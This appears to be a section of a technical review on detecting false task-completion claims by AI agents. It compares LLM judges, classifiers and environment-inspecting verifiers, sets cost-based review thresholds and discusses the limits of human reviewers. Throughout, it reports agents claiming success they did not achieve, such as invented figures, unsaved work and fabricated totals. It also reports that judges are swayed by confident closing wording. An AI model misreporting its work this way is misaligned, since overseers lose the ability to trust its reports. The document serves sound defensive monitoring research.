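| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
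| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

With so few runs, a judge that guessed would score between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. Only Sonnet ever scored above 0.58, and its best result is probably due in part to luck, since it is the highest of 28 results.

Advani attributes the failure to confident closing language. Three of the judges rated runs with assertive closings as more complete than runs whose closings reported failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because agents that report failure usually have failed, and a good judge would also rate their runs lower. Removing the closing message, a more direct test, raised AUROC by at most 0.08 and lowered it slightly for DeepSeek-R1, so confident wording explains only a small part of the problem. Without the closing message, the judges still could not tell from the tool calls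 whether the task was done.

The task specification should have made judging much easier, because a judge could compare the expected actions with the actual ones. Advani compares Sonnet's score with the specification, 0.632, to its best score, 0.640, and concludes that judges have enough information but don't use it. The plain transcript is a fairer baseline, because the specification was added to it. Over that baseline, Sonnet gained 0.06, GPT-4o 0.04 and Llama nothing. Advani's conclusion still looks right, because a judge that used the expected actions well should have gained far more.

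A second test, on AppWorld, provides less evidence about false completions than it seems to. Judges saw a list of the agent's app calls and had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The best AUROC was 0.54. But the set contained 100 false claims and 100 admitted failures, so the correct answer was always "no". A perfect judge would have given all 200 runs the same verdict and scored 0.5.

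### Text classifiers

Simple classifiers did much better than the judges on the tau2-bench runs. Advani trained a linear classifier and one built from decision trees on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small neural language model. All three learned from labeled examples of true and false claims.

| What was new in the test runs | Linear | Decision trees | DeBERTa |
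|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the run itself | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| The agent's model | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| The task | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| The domain (airline to retail or the reverse) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The classifiers transferred well to new agents, less well to new tasks and poorly to a new domain. This suggests that much of what they learned is which requests tend to go wrong and how agents word their replies to those requests. That information can help reviewers choose which runs to review, and the decision-tree classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

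The decision-tree classifier also struggled with the 50 honest failures that GPT-4o had rewritten as claims of success. All 50 had become false claims, but the classifier gave only 10 of them a more than 50% probability of being false. It got those 10 right, though Advani counts them as cases in which the rewriting fooled it.

An operator moving to a new domain will probably need to label some data there. The linear classifier's AUROC rose to 0.79 with 50 examples of each class from the new domain, and to 0.83 with 100. With the same additions, the decision trees' AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, probably because the trees overfitted the few new examples.

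### Selecting screenshots

A web agent's run can include dozens of screenshots, and a single one may contradict its claim. The WebVoyager judge looks at up to 30 screenshots at once, and WebJudge picks at most five for the whole task. The Universal Verifier built by Rosset and colleagues chooses screenshots separately for each requirement. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a list of scored criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. Some criteria are conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable.
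2. The model scores the criteria a first time using only the agent's text and actions.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. For each criterion, it keeps the few most relevant screenshots, preferring later ones when ratings are tied.
5. It writes down what each of these screenshots shows about the criterion, and drops conditional criteria that turned out not to apply.
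6. It scores the criteria again with the screenshots, which override the agent's account wherever the two conflict. A difference from the first score can reveal an invented claim.
7. It looks for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate.
8. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
9. It locates and classifies any failures.

In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%. One of the agent's screenshots showed the paper's abstract, which gave 2.8%, and the verifier detected the discrepancy. Missing evidence can also count against the agent. If an agent names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions, the verifier fails the run.

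The Universal Verifier caught 92% of failures on the external test set and 99% on the in-house runs, with false-alarm rates of 31% and 32%. It agreed with the external labels about as well as two annotators agreed with each other (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57), but those annotators had revised their labels after seeing its verdicts.

Rosset and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with other models on the in-house set, which allows comparisons between monitors that use the same model. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier's d′ was about 1.5, against 0.8 for the WebVoyager judge. With o4-mini, it was 1.7, against 1.2 for WebJudge. Both gaps are smaller than the earlier one with GPT-5.2, and only the GPT-5.2 gap is clearly larger than chance in a set of 140 runs. Still, the figures suggest that careful selection of evidence helps any model, and helps stronger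 models more. Rosset and colleagues credit the design of the criteria with about half of the improvement in agreement during development, so these gains don't come from screenshot selection alone.

The procedure requires many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65, though most of them can run in parallel.

### Inspecting the environment

Even a complete set of screenshots can't show whether the agent's work was saved. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA monitor can examine the machine after the agent stops by taking new screenshots, reading files and querying app databases. It first looks at which apps and files exist, then writes its list of requirements and chooses checks for each one.

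VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence as attested or asserted. Attested evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence is a record of what the agent claimed or intended, such as its closing message or a screenshot of a form it was about to submit. Asserted evidence can help a monitor decide where to look, but it can't establish that a requirement was met.

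The monitor also distinguishes stored data from temporary displays. Text on the screen proves that the agent typed it, but the monitor needs the file to confirm that the agent saved it. One attested reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but the monitor rejects a requirement only if two separate checks contradict it. The monitor judges the run a success if it confirms every mandatory requirement and a failure if it rejects any of them. Otherwise, it abstains. The software around the model assigns the labels and applies these rules, so the model can't label the agent's claim as a fact.

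Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a script that a model had written to check each task. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. In the published results, a false positive is a failed task accepted as complete. The false-positive rates in the three environments were 7.7%, 13.9% and 5.4% for VeriCUA, and 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% for the screenshot judge. In the table, failure is instead the positive class, and VeriCUA's abstentions count as flags. Each cell gives the sensitivity, then the false-alarm rate.

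| Monitor | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 85%, 30% | 72%, 25% | 75%, 40% |
| Generated script | 83%, 15% | 74%, 22% | 78%, 28% |
| VeriCUA | 92%, 12% | 86%, 29% | 95%, 40% |

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA made fewer errors of both kinds than either of the other monitors. In the other two environments, it caught many more failures than the screenshot judge at a similar false-alarm rate. Its d′ was higher in all three environments, at 2.6, 1.6 and 1.9, compared with 1.5, 1.3 and 0.9 for the screenshot judge, so its advantage comes from better discrimination between finished and unfinished tasks, not only from a stricter threshold.

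In a further experiment on AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues restricted VeriCUA to what it could see on the screen, then let it read files and databases as well. It wrongly accepted three failed runs either way. But with the stored data, it failed to confirm only 12% of successful runs, down from 42%, because the data contained evidence that the screen didn't show. In one successful run, the agent had queued media in a certain order. Both rival monitors rejected the run, but VeriCUA confirmed the order from the app's playback database.

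VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of false reports of completion overall, and more than either alternative in every environment. The generated scripts did worst on ScienceBoard, where they rarely rejected a false report. They had access to the environment, but they were written without first inspecting the software, and some looked for the result in the wrong place.

#### Judges with tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much better the same model judges agent runs when it can investigate with tools. Their benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the last two groups, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the environment as the agent had left it. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59 to 72, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64 to 77. GPT-5 mini gained 18 to 31 points on office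 tasks but only 2 on databases.

F1 makes these results hard to interpret. If success is the positive class and half of the runs succeed, a judge that accepts every run scores 67. The files and office portions are roughly balanced, so a score of 72 may be only modestly better than that. The gains from tools are more informative than the scores.

Letting monitors investigate more helped, but having them think more did not reliably improve their judgments. DeepSeek's F1 rose as Shi and colleagues let it take more turns, especially when the limit had been low. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its average score from 72 to 76, but high effort lowered it to 74. Adding other kinds of input did not always help either. On word-processing tasks, judges did best with screenshots alone and did worse when a text description of the screen was added.

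#### Combining the state with the record

A database can show that a report exists but not whether the agent invented the numbers in it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that had to update a report on a user's spending. The saved report listed $1,147 for Amazon, while the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48. The final state included the $1,147 figure, but the $1,832.48 total appeared only in the record of the agent's steps.

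The comparison covered five monitors, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used 2,586 individual requirements from 100 such tasks. People had labeled about 30% of the requirements as unmet, the positive class here.

| Monitor | Final state | Record of steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| SAURON | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |
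| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |

Autorubric, which reads only the agent's reply, did far worse than the monitors that could inspect the state. But Agent-as-a-Judge had access to everything and barely beat the 0.46 that a rule marking every requirement as unmet would score. It was designed for programming tasks, so the comparison may be unfair, but the result still shows that a monitor with access to the evidence may not use it well.

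SAURON, the monitor that Sanayei and colleagues built, must cite a source for every finding. A program compares exact values with the source, and a separate model checks looser statements, seeing only the statement and the cited passage. In 637 pairs of altered and clean runs, SAURON flagged 97% of the faults and 2% of the clean runs, a paired discrimination of 0.95. Requiring and checking citations addresses the problem in Mohammadi's study, where the judge had the whole record and still approved an action that did not appear in it.

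The monitor needs a rule for cases where the conversation and the environment's state disagree. *Veritas* (2026), which has a language model write checks for agent tasks, gives priority to the state wherever it can settle a requirement, so nothing in the conversation can overturn a failed state check. When the environment is no longer available, a monitor can sometimes rebuild it. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs a customer's shopping cart by reapplying the successful tool results in order, and uses a language model only for questions of meaning or quality that can't be settled from the record.

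### Why some studies find judges near chance and others find them 90% accurate

Advani's judges were barely better than guessing. Sun and colleagues got better results from single-call judges on OSReward, a collection of 1,019 computer-use runs, where the judges agreed with human labels 87% to 90% of the time. On OSReward's hard subset of 284 runs, the same judges with the same evidence were right only 57% to 70% of the time.

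| Judge | All 1,019 runs | 284 hard runs | Other 735 runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 98% |

Judges were almost always right on nearly three-quarters of the runs and often wrong on the rest, so overall accuracy depends mainly on how many hard runs a test contains. If the designers chose the hard runs partly because judges had misjudged them, we should expect low scores on that subset.

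A test set of completion claims, such as Advani's, resembles the hard subset more than the full collection because it leaves out obvious failures, where the agent gave up, hit an error or ran out of steps. A monitor's accuracy on a general collection of runs is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges completion claims.

The evidence also differed. Advani's judges could read the transcript but couldn't query the airline's database. They were told to reply with a single line giving a verdict and a confidence, so models that don't reason privately before answering had little opportunity to work through the transcript. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini do reason before answering and scored no higher.

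Advani's models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. A better model helps with hard cases, as the 13-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on the hard runs suggests, but it is unlikely to help when the evidence is missing. For example, Mohammadi's reply-only judge would have had zero paired discrimination on the unchanged replies with any model.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same false claims. A useful experiment would give a current model Advani's 200 runs, first with the transcript alone and then with access to the final database. A large improvement with the transcript alone would point to the older models and the answer format as the cause. An improvement only with database access would mean that the transcripts don't contain enough evidence.

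### When a second monitor helps

A second monitor is useful if it catches errors that the first one makes. Suppose two monitors have the same d′ and their scores have a correlation of ρ among claims of the same kind, true or false. In the standard model, averaging their scores gives:

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

A monitor with a d′ of 1.5 has an AUROC of 0.86. Averaging the scores of two such monitors raises the AUROC to 0.93 if their errors are independent and to 0.89 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging hardly changes the AUROC.

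For monitors of unequal quality, the best weighted average gives:

combined d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The weaker monitor should get a positive weight only if its d′ is greater than ρ times the stronger monitor's. Otherwise, its score mostly repeats information already in the stronger monitor's score, with added noise.

Advani combined the trained classifier with a language-model judge, weighted 75% and 25%, and AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.855. The classifier's d′ was 1.37, and the judge's was 0.51 if it was the best judge, with an AUROC of 0.640. The two scores correlated at 0.41, partly because both tend to be higher for false claims. Removing that part leaves a correlation of about 0.34. The judge's d′ only just exceeds 0.34 × 1.37, or 0.47, so the signal detection model predicts almost no gain from adding it. Even fully independent errors would raise AUROC only to 0.850. The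 reported gain is larger than that, but in a set of about 200 runs it could easily be due to chance.

Repeating the same judge is even less promising. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the step judge, which tripled the running time with no measurable gain. Recall was 84%, compared with 86% for a single pass. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented statements, and in 32 of those runs none of the three samples had flagged anything. Flagging a run whenever any sample did so would have raised recall on invented statements from 16% to 36%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. At a base rate of 5%, precision would have fallen from 82% to 70%. This rule has mostly the same effect as a stricter threshold, which an operator can apply in less time to a single judge with a usable score.

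Sun and colleagues found the same with a judge that scores a run from its last few frames. Ten repetitions raised its accuracy on OSReward by about one percentage point. New evidence helped more than repetition. On a set of difficult phone runs, VeriCUA's best single pass agreed with the reference labels 79% of the time, and three passes using the same kinds of checks agreed 81%. Adding a pass that could also look at images raised agreement to 87%, and most of the benefit remained when the total number of passes stayed the same.

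An operator who can run two monitors should give them different evidence. One could check the database while the other compares each statement in the agent's reply with the record of the agent's steps. The operator can test the pair before deploying it by counting how many of the first monitor's misses the second catches and how many false alarms it adds.

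## Setting the threshold from costs, and what to refer to a person

A monitor needs a threshold however good its evidence is, and the best threshold depends on how common false claims are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### The cost rule

Suppose a false refund claim costs an airline $210 if nobody catches it, and a person can check any claim for $10 and always gets it right. A miss then costs $200 more than catching the false claim, and a false alarm costs $10 more than leaving a true claim unchecked. These differences are the net costs, C_miss and C_FA.

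If a claim has probability p of being false, letting it stand costs p × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The monitor should flag a claim even if it is 95% likely to be true, because one miss costs as much as 20 needless reviews.

Put in terms of odds, the rule is to flag when the odds that the claim is false exceed C_FA ÷ C_miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how much more often that exact level of suspicion occurs among false claims than among true ones. (The likelihood ratio of a flag, used earlier, covers every level above the threshold.) The monitor should therefore flag when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds:

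β = [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (C_FA ÷ C_miss)

In the standard model, where the two bell curves have equal widths, this puts the criterion at:

c = ln β ÷ d′

At a base rate of 7%, β is 13.3 × 0.05, or 0.66. For a monitor with a d′ of 1.5, this gives a slightly strict c of −0.27. An operator who wanted as many correct verdicts as possible would weight both errors equally, which gives a β of 13.3 and a very lenient c of 1.72. The table compares these thresholds with two policies that need no monitor, with net costs given per 1,000 claims.

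| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every claim | 0 | 0 | 93% | $14,000 |
| Maximize accuracy | 0.16 | 0.01 | 93.5% | $11,750 |
| Minimize cost | 0.85 | 0.32 | 69% | $5,090 |
| Review every claim | 1 | 1 | 7% | $9,300 |

The most accurate threshold costs more than twice as much as the cheapest one and more than reviewing every claim. The cheapest threshold flags 354 claims, only 59 of which are false.

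The formula for c assumes bell curves, and few monitors give scores that are true probabilities. An operator can avoid both problems by measuring the miss rate and false-alarm rate at many thresholds on a labeled test set and choosing the threshold that minimizes:

base rate × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × C_FA

The base rate in this sum has to be the deployed agent's, not the test set's.

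### When a monitor is not worth running

A monitor has to lead to lower costs than either of the two simple policies. The table uses the same d′ and error costs, with the best threshold for each base rate.

| Base rate | Trust every claim | Review every claim | Use the monitor | Saving over the cheaper simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $800 | $9,960 | $730 | $70 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $9,900 | $1,590 | $410 |
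| 7% | $14,000 | $9,300 | $5,090 | $4,210 |
| 12% | $24,000 | $8,800 | $5,990 | $2,810 |
| 40% | $80,000 | $6,000 | $5,540 | $460 |
| 71% | $142,000 | $2,900 | $2,860 | $40 |

The monitor saves most when the base rate of false claims is near 4.8%, where trusting every claim costs the same as reviewing every claim. When false claims are much rarer, trusting everything costs little, and when they are much more common, nearly every claim is worth reviewing anyway. Changing the cost ratio has a similar effect. At a base rate of 7%, the monitor saves only $220 if a miss costs $20 net and $610 if it costs $2,000.

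These savings don't account for the cost of running the monitor. VeriCUA, the monitor that inspects the machine after the agent stops, used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per phone task in one of Sun and colleagues' tests. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that is about 8 cents per claim. The saving is more than $4 per claim at a base rate of 7%, but only about 7 cents at 0.4%, the rate in Advani's telecom runs.

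A monitor that gives only verdicts is useful over a narrower range of base rates, because the operator can't move its threshold. Its verdicts are worth acting on only if more than 4.8% of flagged claims and less than 4.8% of unflagged claims are false. The monitor in the running example, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meets both conditions when the base rate is between about 0.8% and 10%. The base rates in Advani's three domains all fall outside that range, even though the pooled rate of 7% is inside it. In telecom, only 2.4% of flagged claims are false, so the operator should ignore the flags. In airline and retail, 5.3% and 5.7% of unflagged claims are false, so the operator should review everything.

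### Uncertain costs and unequal stakes

An operator may know what a review costs but have only a rough idea of what a miss costs. The table shows what happens at a base rate of 7% if the operator assumes a miss costs $200 and is wrong.

| True net cost of a miss | Threshold probability | Monitor set for the true cost | Monitor set for $200 | Trust every claim | Review every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
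| $50 | 16.7% | $2,360 | $3,480 | $3,500 | $9,300 |
| $200 | 4.8% | $5,090 | $5,090 | $14,000 | $9,300 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | $8,000 | $13,670 | $70,000 | $9,300 |

The threshold set by assuming a miss costs $200 beats both simple policies as long as the true cost is between about $50 and $590. If the operator can assign probabilities to different costs of a miss, and the cost doesn't depend on how suspicious the claim looks, the right figure to use is the average of those costs, weighted by probability, because the total cost rises in proportion to the cost of a miss.

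Two kinds of graph show such comparisons over a whole range of costs. Drummond and Holte's cost curves (2006) combine the base rate and the cost ratio into one number:

x = (base rate × C_miss) ÷ [base rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × C_FA]

Each threshold then becomes a straight line with height x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false-alarm rate. For the verdict-only monitor above, this line is lower than the lines for both simple policies when x is between 0.14 and 0.69. An operator who is sure that x falls in this range can use the monitor without working out the exact costs.

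Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical predictions in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold probability. Net benefit is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by C_FA ÷ C_miss. At the lowest-cost threshold in the example, the monitor's net benefit is 59.3 − 294.4 ÷ 20, or about 44.5 per 1,000 claims, which is equivalent to catching 44.5 false claims with no false alarms. The net benefit is 23.5 for reviewing every claim and zero for trusting every claim.

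Costs also vary from claim to claim. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* says that how much failure detection an agent needs depends on three factors, which are the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and what the agent's design enables it to do. The cost of a false completion depends on what people do because they believe the claim. The airline can still send a missing refund a week later, but a user who thinks a backup exists may delete the original files. If missing a false refund claim costs as much as the refund, the threshold probability is 1.4% for a $686 refund and 33% for a $20 one, so using a single threshold for all refunds would be wasteful.

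Without an explicit estimate of the harm from each kind of error, people may set the threshold in reaction to the most recent disaster. McClelland suggests this happened in the US Navy. In 1987, the radar systems on the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The next year, the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland's account is speculative, but experiments show that people move their thresholds when the harm from errors changes.

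### When reviewers can check only so many claims

The lowest-cost threshold in the example sends 354 of every 1,000 claims to reviewers. If they can check only 100, the operator has to set the threshold so that it flags only the 100 most suspicious claims.

With a d′ of 1.5, those 100 claims include about 36 of the 70 false ones, and the net cost rises from $5,090 to about $7,540. The last of the 100 has an 18% chance of being false, but under the cost rule the reviewers would check any claim above 4.8%. One more review would save about $29 on average, after the usual $10 cost. An operator can compare this figure with the extra cost of overtime or another reviewer. If the reviewers could check 500 claims, the operator should still send them only 354 on cost grounds, and could use some of the remaining time to label a random sample.

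When the stakes differ, reviewers should start with the claims where a check has the highest expected saving, which are not always the most suspicious ones. The expected saving is p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_FA. A $686 refund claim with a 5% chance of being false has an expected saving of about $25, while a $20 claim with a 50% chance has an expected saving of $5.

A fixed flag rate can also hide changes in the agent. If the agent improves, reviewers receive the same number of flags but find fewer false claims among them. If it gets worse, the number of flags doesn't rise, and more false claims go unchecked.

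### A third verdict

So far, every flag has led to a review. A monitor can also reject a claim by itself, for example by sending the agent back to redo the task, and refer only the doubtful cases to a person. Let M be the cost of accepting a false claim, F the cost of rejecting a true one, and r the cost of a review by someone who is always right. The average costs are then:

- accept: p × M
- reject: (1 − p) × F
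- refer: r

Referring is cheapest when:

r ÷ M < p < 1 − r ÷ F

With M at $210 and r at $10, the lower threshold is 4.8%, the same as before. If redoing a finished task costs $50, the upper threshold is 80%. The monitor should accept claims below 4.8%, reject those above 80% and refer the rest. If a review cost more than about $40, the lower threshold would exceed the upper one, and referring would never be the cheapest choice.

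The upper threshold matters little when false claims are rare. If 7% of claims are false and d′ is 1.5, only about 2 in 1,000 claims have more than an 80% chance of being false, so the monitor would almost always either accept a claim or refer it to a person.

VeriCUA also has abstention as a third verdict, although Sun and colleagues did not derive its abstention rule from costs. On the 361 OSWorld desktop tasks, it decided 78% of the runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. With abstentions counted as verdicts of failure, its accuracy over all runs was 79.5%.

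| VeriCUA's verdict | Runs | Actually failed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 142 | 28 | 20% |
| Abstain | 79 | 37 | 47% |
| Failure | 140 | 136 | 97% |

Close to half of the abstentions were failures, so a person's judgment would add most on these runs. A perfect reviewer of the 79 abstentions would raise overall accuracy to 91%, and a reviewer who was right three-quarters of the time would raise it to about 86%.

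But a monitor that abstains when evidence is missing can still accept runs that are worth the cost of a review. By the official labels, a fifth of the runs that VeriCUA accepted had failed. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of those 28 failures to mistakes in the official checker, which leaves about 10, or 7% of the accepted runs. This is still above the 4.8% threshold, so an operator with the costs in the example would send the accepted runs to a person too.

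Forcing a verdict can cause more successful runs to be rejected. In another test, Sun and colleagues combined three passes of VeriCUA on 115 phone runs and let the combination abstain when no pass reached a verdict or when the verdicts conflicted. It rejected 2 successful runs, while a majority vote over the same passes, with abstentions counted as failures, rejected about 20.

A second look can also help decide which rejections are safe to automate. On OSReward's recorded runs, a quick first judgment gave 625 failure verdicts, of which 84% were correct. VeriCUA's fuller investigation confirmed only 179 of them, and 93% of those were correct. Of the other 446, about 80% were correct. An operator whose upper threshold was 90% could automate the confirmed rejections and refer the others to a person.

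Accuracy on decided cases is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of cases the monitor decides, because a monitor can raise its accuracy by deciding only the easy ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when declined cases pass to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what matters. The derivation above gives every referral the same cost, r, which is correct only if the reviewer's errors cost the same on every case. The same paper cites evidence that strong language models abstain poorly on unanswerable questions and that their stated confidence is unreliable. Telling a monitor to abstain when unsure is therefore less dependable than a rule like VeriCUA's, which ties abstention to missing evidence.

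### The reviewer as a second detector

Reviewers also miss false claims and reject true ones, so they too have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company judge a web agent's finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. Each participant judged four runs with the agent's ordinary record and four with a new interface that listed the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

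The participants were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface, and took nearly four minutes per run. Their results imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either one. With the ordinary record, they also rejected 2 of 24 correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.5, the same as the monitor in the example. The new interface raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This may be because its check marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed the requirement as met.

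In some setups, a claim counts as false only when the monitor flags it and a reviewer agrees. If the two make errors independently, their hit rates multiply, so a monitor that catches 85% of false claims and a reviewer who catches 54% of them together catch 46%. Adding a fallible reviewer in this way reduces false alarms but increases misses.

A less reliable reviewer should also receive fewer claims. If reviewers catch a share h of the false claims they see and never reject a true one, the lower threshold becomes:

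r ÷ (h × M)

With h at 54%, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 8.8%, and referrals fall from 354 to 218 per 1,000 claims. The total cost of reviews and uncaught false claims is about $11,140, compared with $5,790 for perfect reviewers at their best threshold. Reviewing everything would cost $16,740, more than the $14,700 for trusting everything.

People also miss many errors in code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the available checks. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functionality, yet they left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified defects when a failed check came with a comment explaining the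 problem. A flag that points to specific evidence will therefore probably help a reviewer more than a bare warning. But the explanation has to be right, because a monitor's reasoning can sway the people who read it.

The participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Time spent may therefore be a better warning sign than confidence, although fixing the defect after finding it could account for part of the difference. Programming experience helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

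#### Rare false claims

Errors were common in both studies. When errors are rare, people may miss an even larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect among radiologists. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference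 could be due to chance.

The radiologists' c was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so they were more conservative when cancer was rare. Their d′ was lower in the clinic, at 1.4 compared with 1.8, but with only 50 cancers this gap could easily be chance. Besides the share of cancers, the settings differed in that only the clinical readings seemed to affect real patients.

The cost rule also calls for a more lenient threshold when false claims are rarer, so greater leniency is not necessarily a mistake. But people may also stop looking sooner or lose concentration, and then they gather less evidence as well as shifting their threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether their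 minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rarer. Since the experiment did not control when people's minds wandered, it can't fully establish that mind wandering caused those misses.

When a reviewer sees only flagged claims, the share of those claims that are false is the monitor's positive predictive value, not the base rate. At the lowest-cost threshold in the example, 17% of flagged claims are false, compared with 7% of all claims. A monitor that screens out many true claims may therefore make reviewers more alert as well as saving them time. In telecom, 2.4% of the verdict-only monitor's flags are correct, so false claims would still be rare among those the reviewers see. The experiments involve finding a target in an image, though, and checking whether a refund went through may work differently.

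People may also miss a particular kind of error because it is rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who mostly see missing refunds might overlook an invented cancellation.

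#### Too many false alarms

Frequent false alarms can make people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off approval prompts that could appear hundreds of times per session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do to the files.

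*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a gradual version of this among people who review code written by agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code by Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Better code or justified trust could also raise approval rates, but the paper's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests habituation is the more likely cause. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time.

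If reviewers tire, flagging more claims can lead them to catch fewer false ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about approval requests. In the example, raising the number of flags from 100 to 354 per 1,000 claims sends reviewers 59 false claims instead of 36. If they catch 90% of the false claims among 100 flags, they will catch fewer in total among 354 only if that rate falls below 54%. The cost rule with a fixed r and h doesn't account for fatigue, so an operator should measure the reviewers' hit rate at the workload they will actually have.

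#### Planting known false claims

Mixing claims already known to be false into the queue is one way to measure that hit rate, and may also raise it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, half or all of which contained the letter, raised the hit rate on the original 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students had not simply become more willing to report a target. Many countries require a similar system in airport baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real bags.

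The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

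For an operator, this means planting several kinds of false completion, such as missing refunds, unsaved files and invented statements, and tracking the hit rate for each. Adding 20 planted claims to a queue of 100 takes up a sixth of the reviewers' effort, or pushes out 20 real claims if capacity is fixed. The operator also has to leave the planted claims out when calculating the monitor's precision or the agent's base rate.

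## Using verdicts to estimate success rates and to train agents

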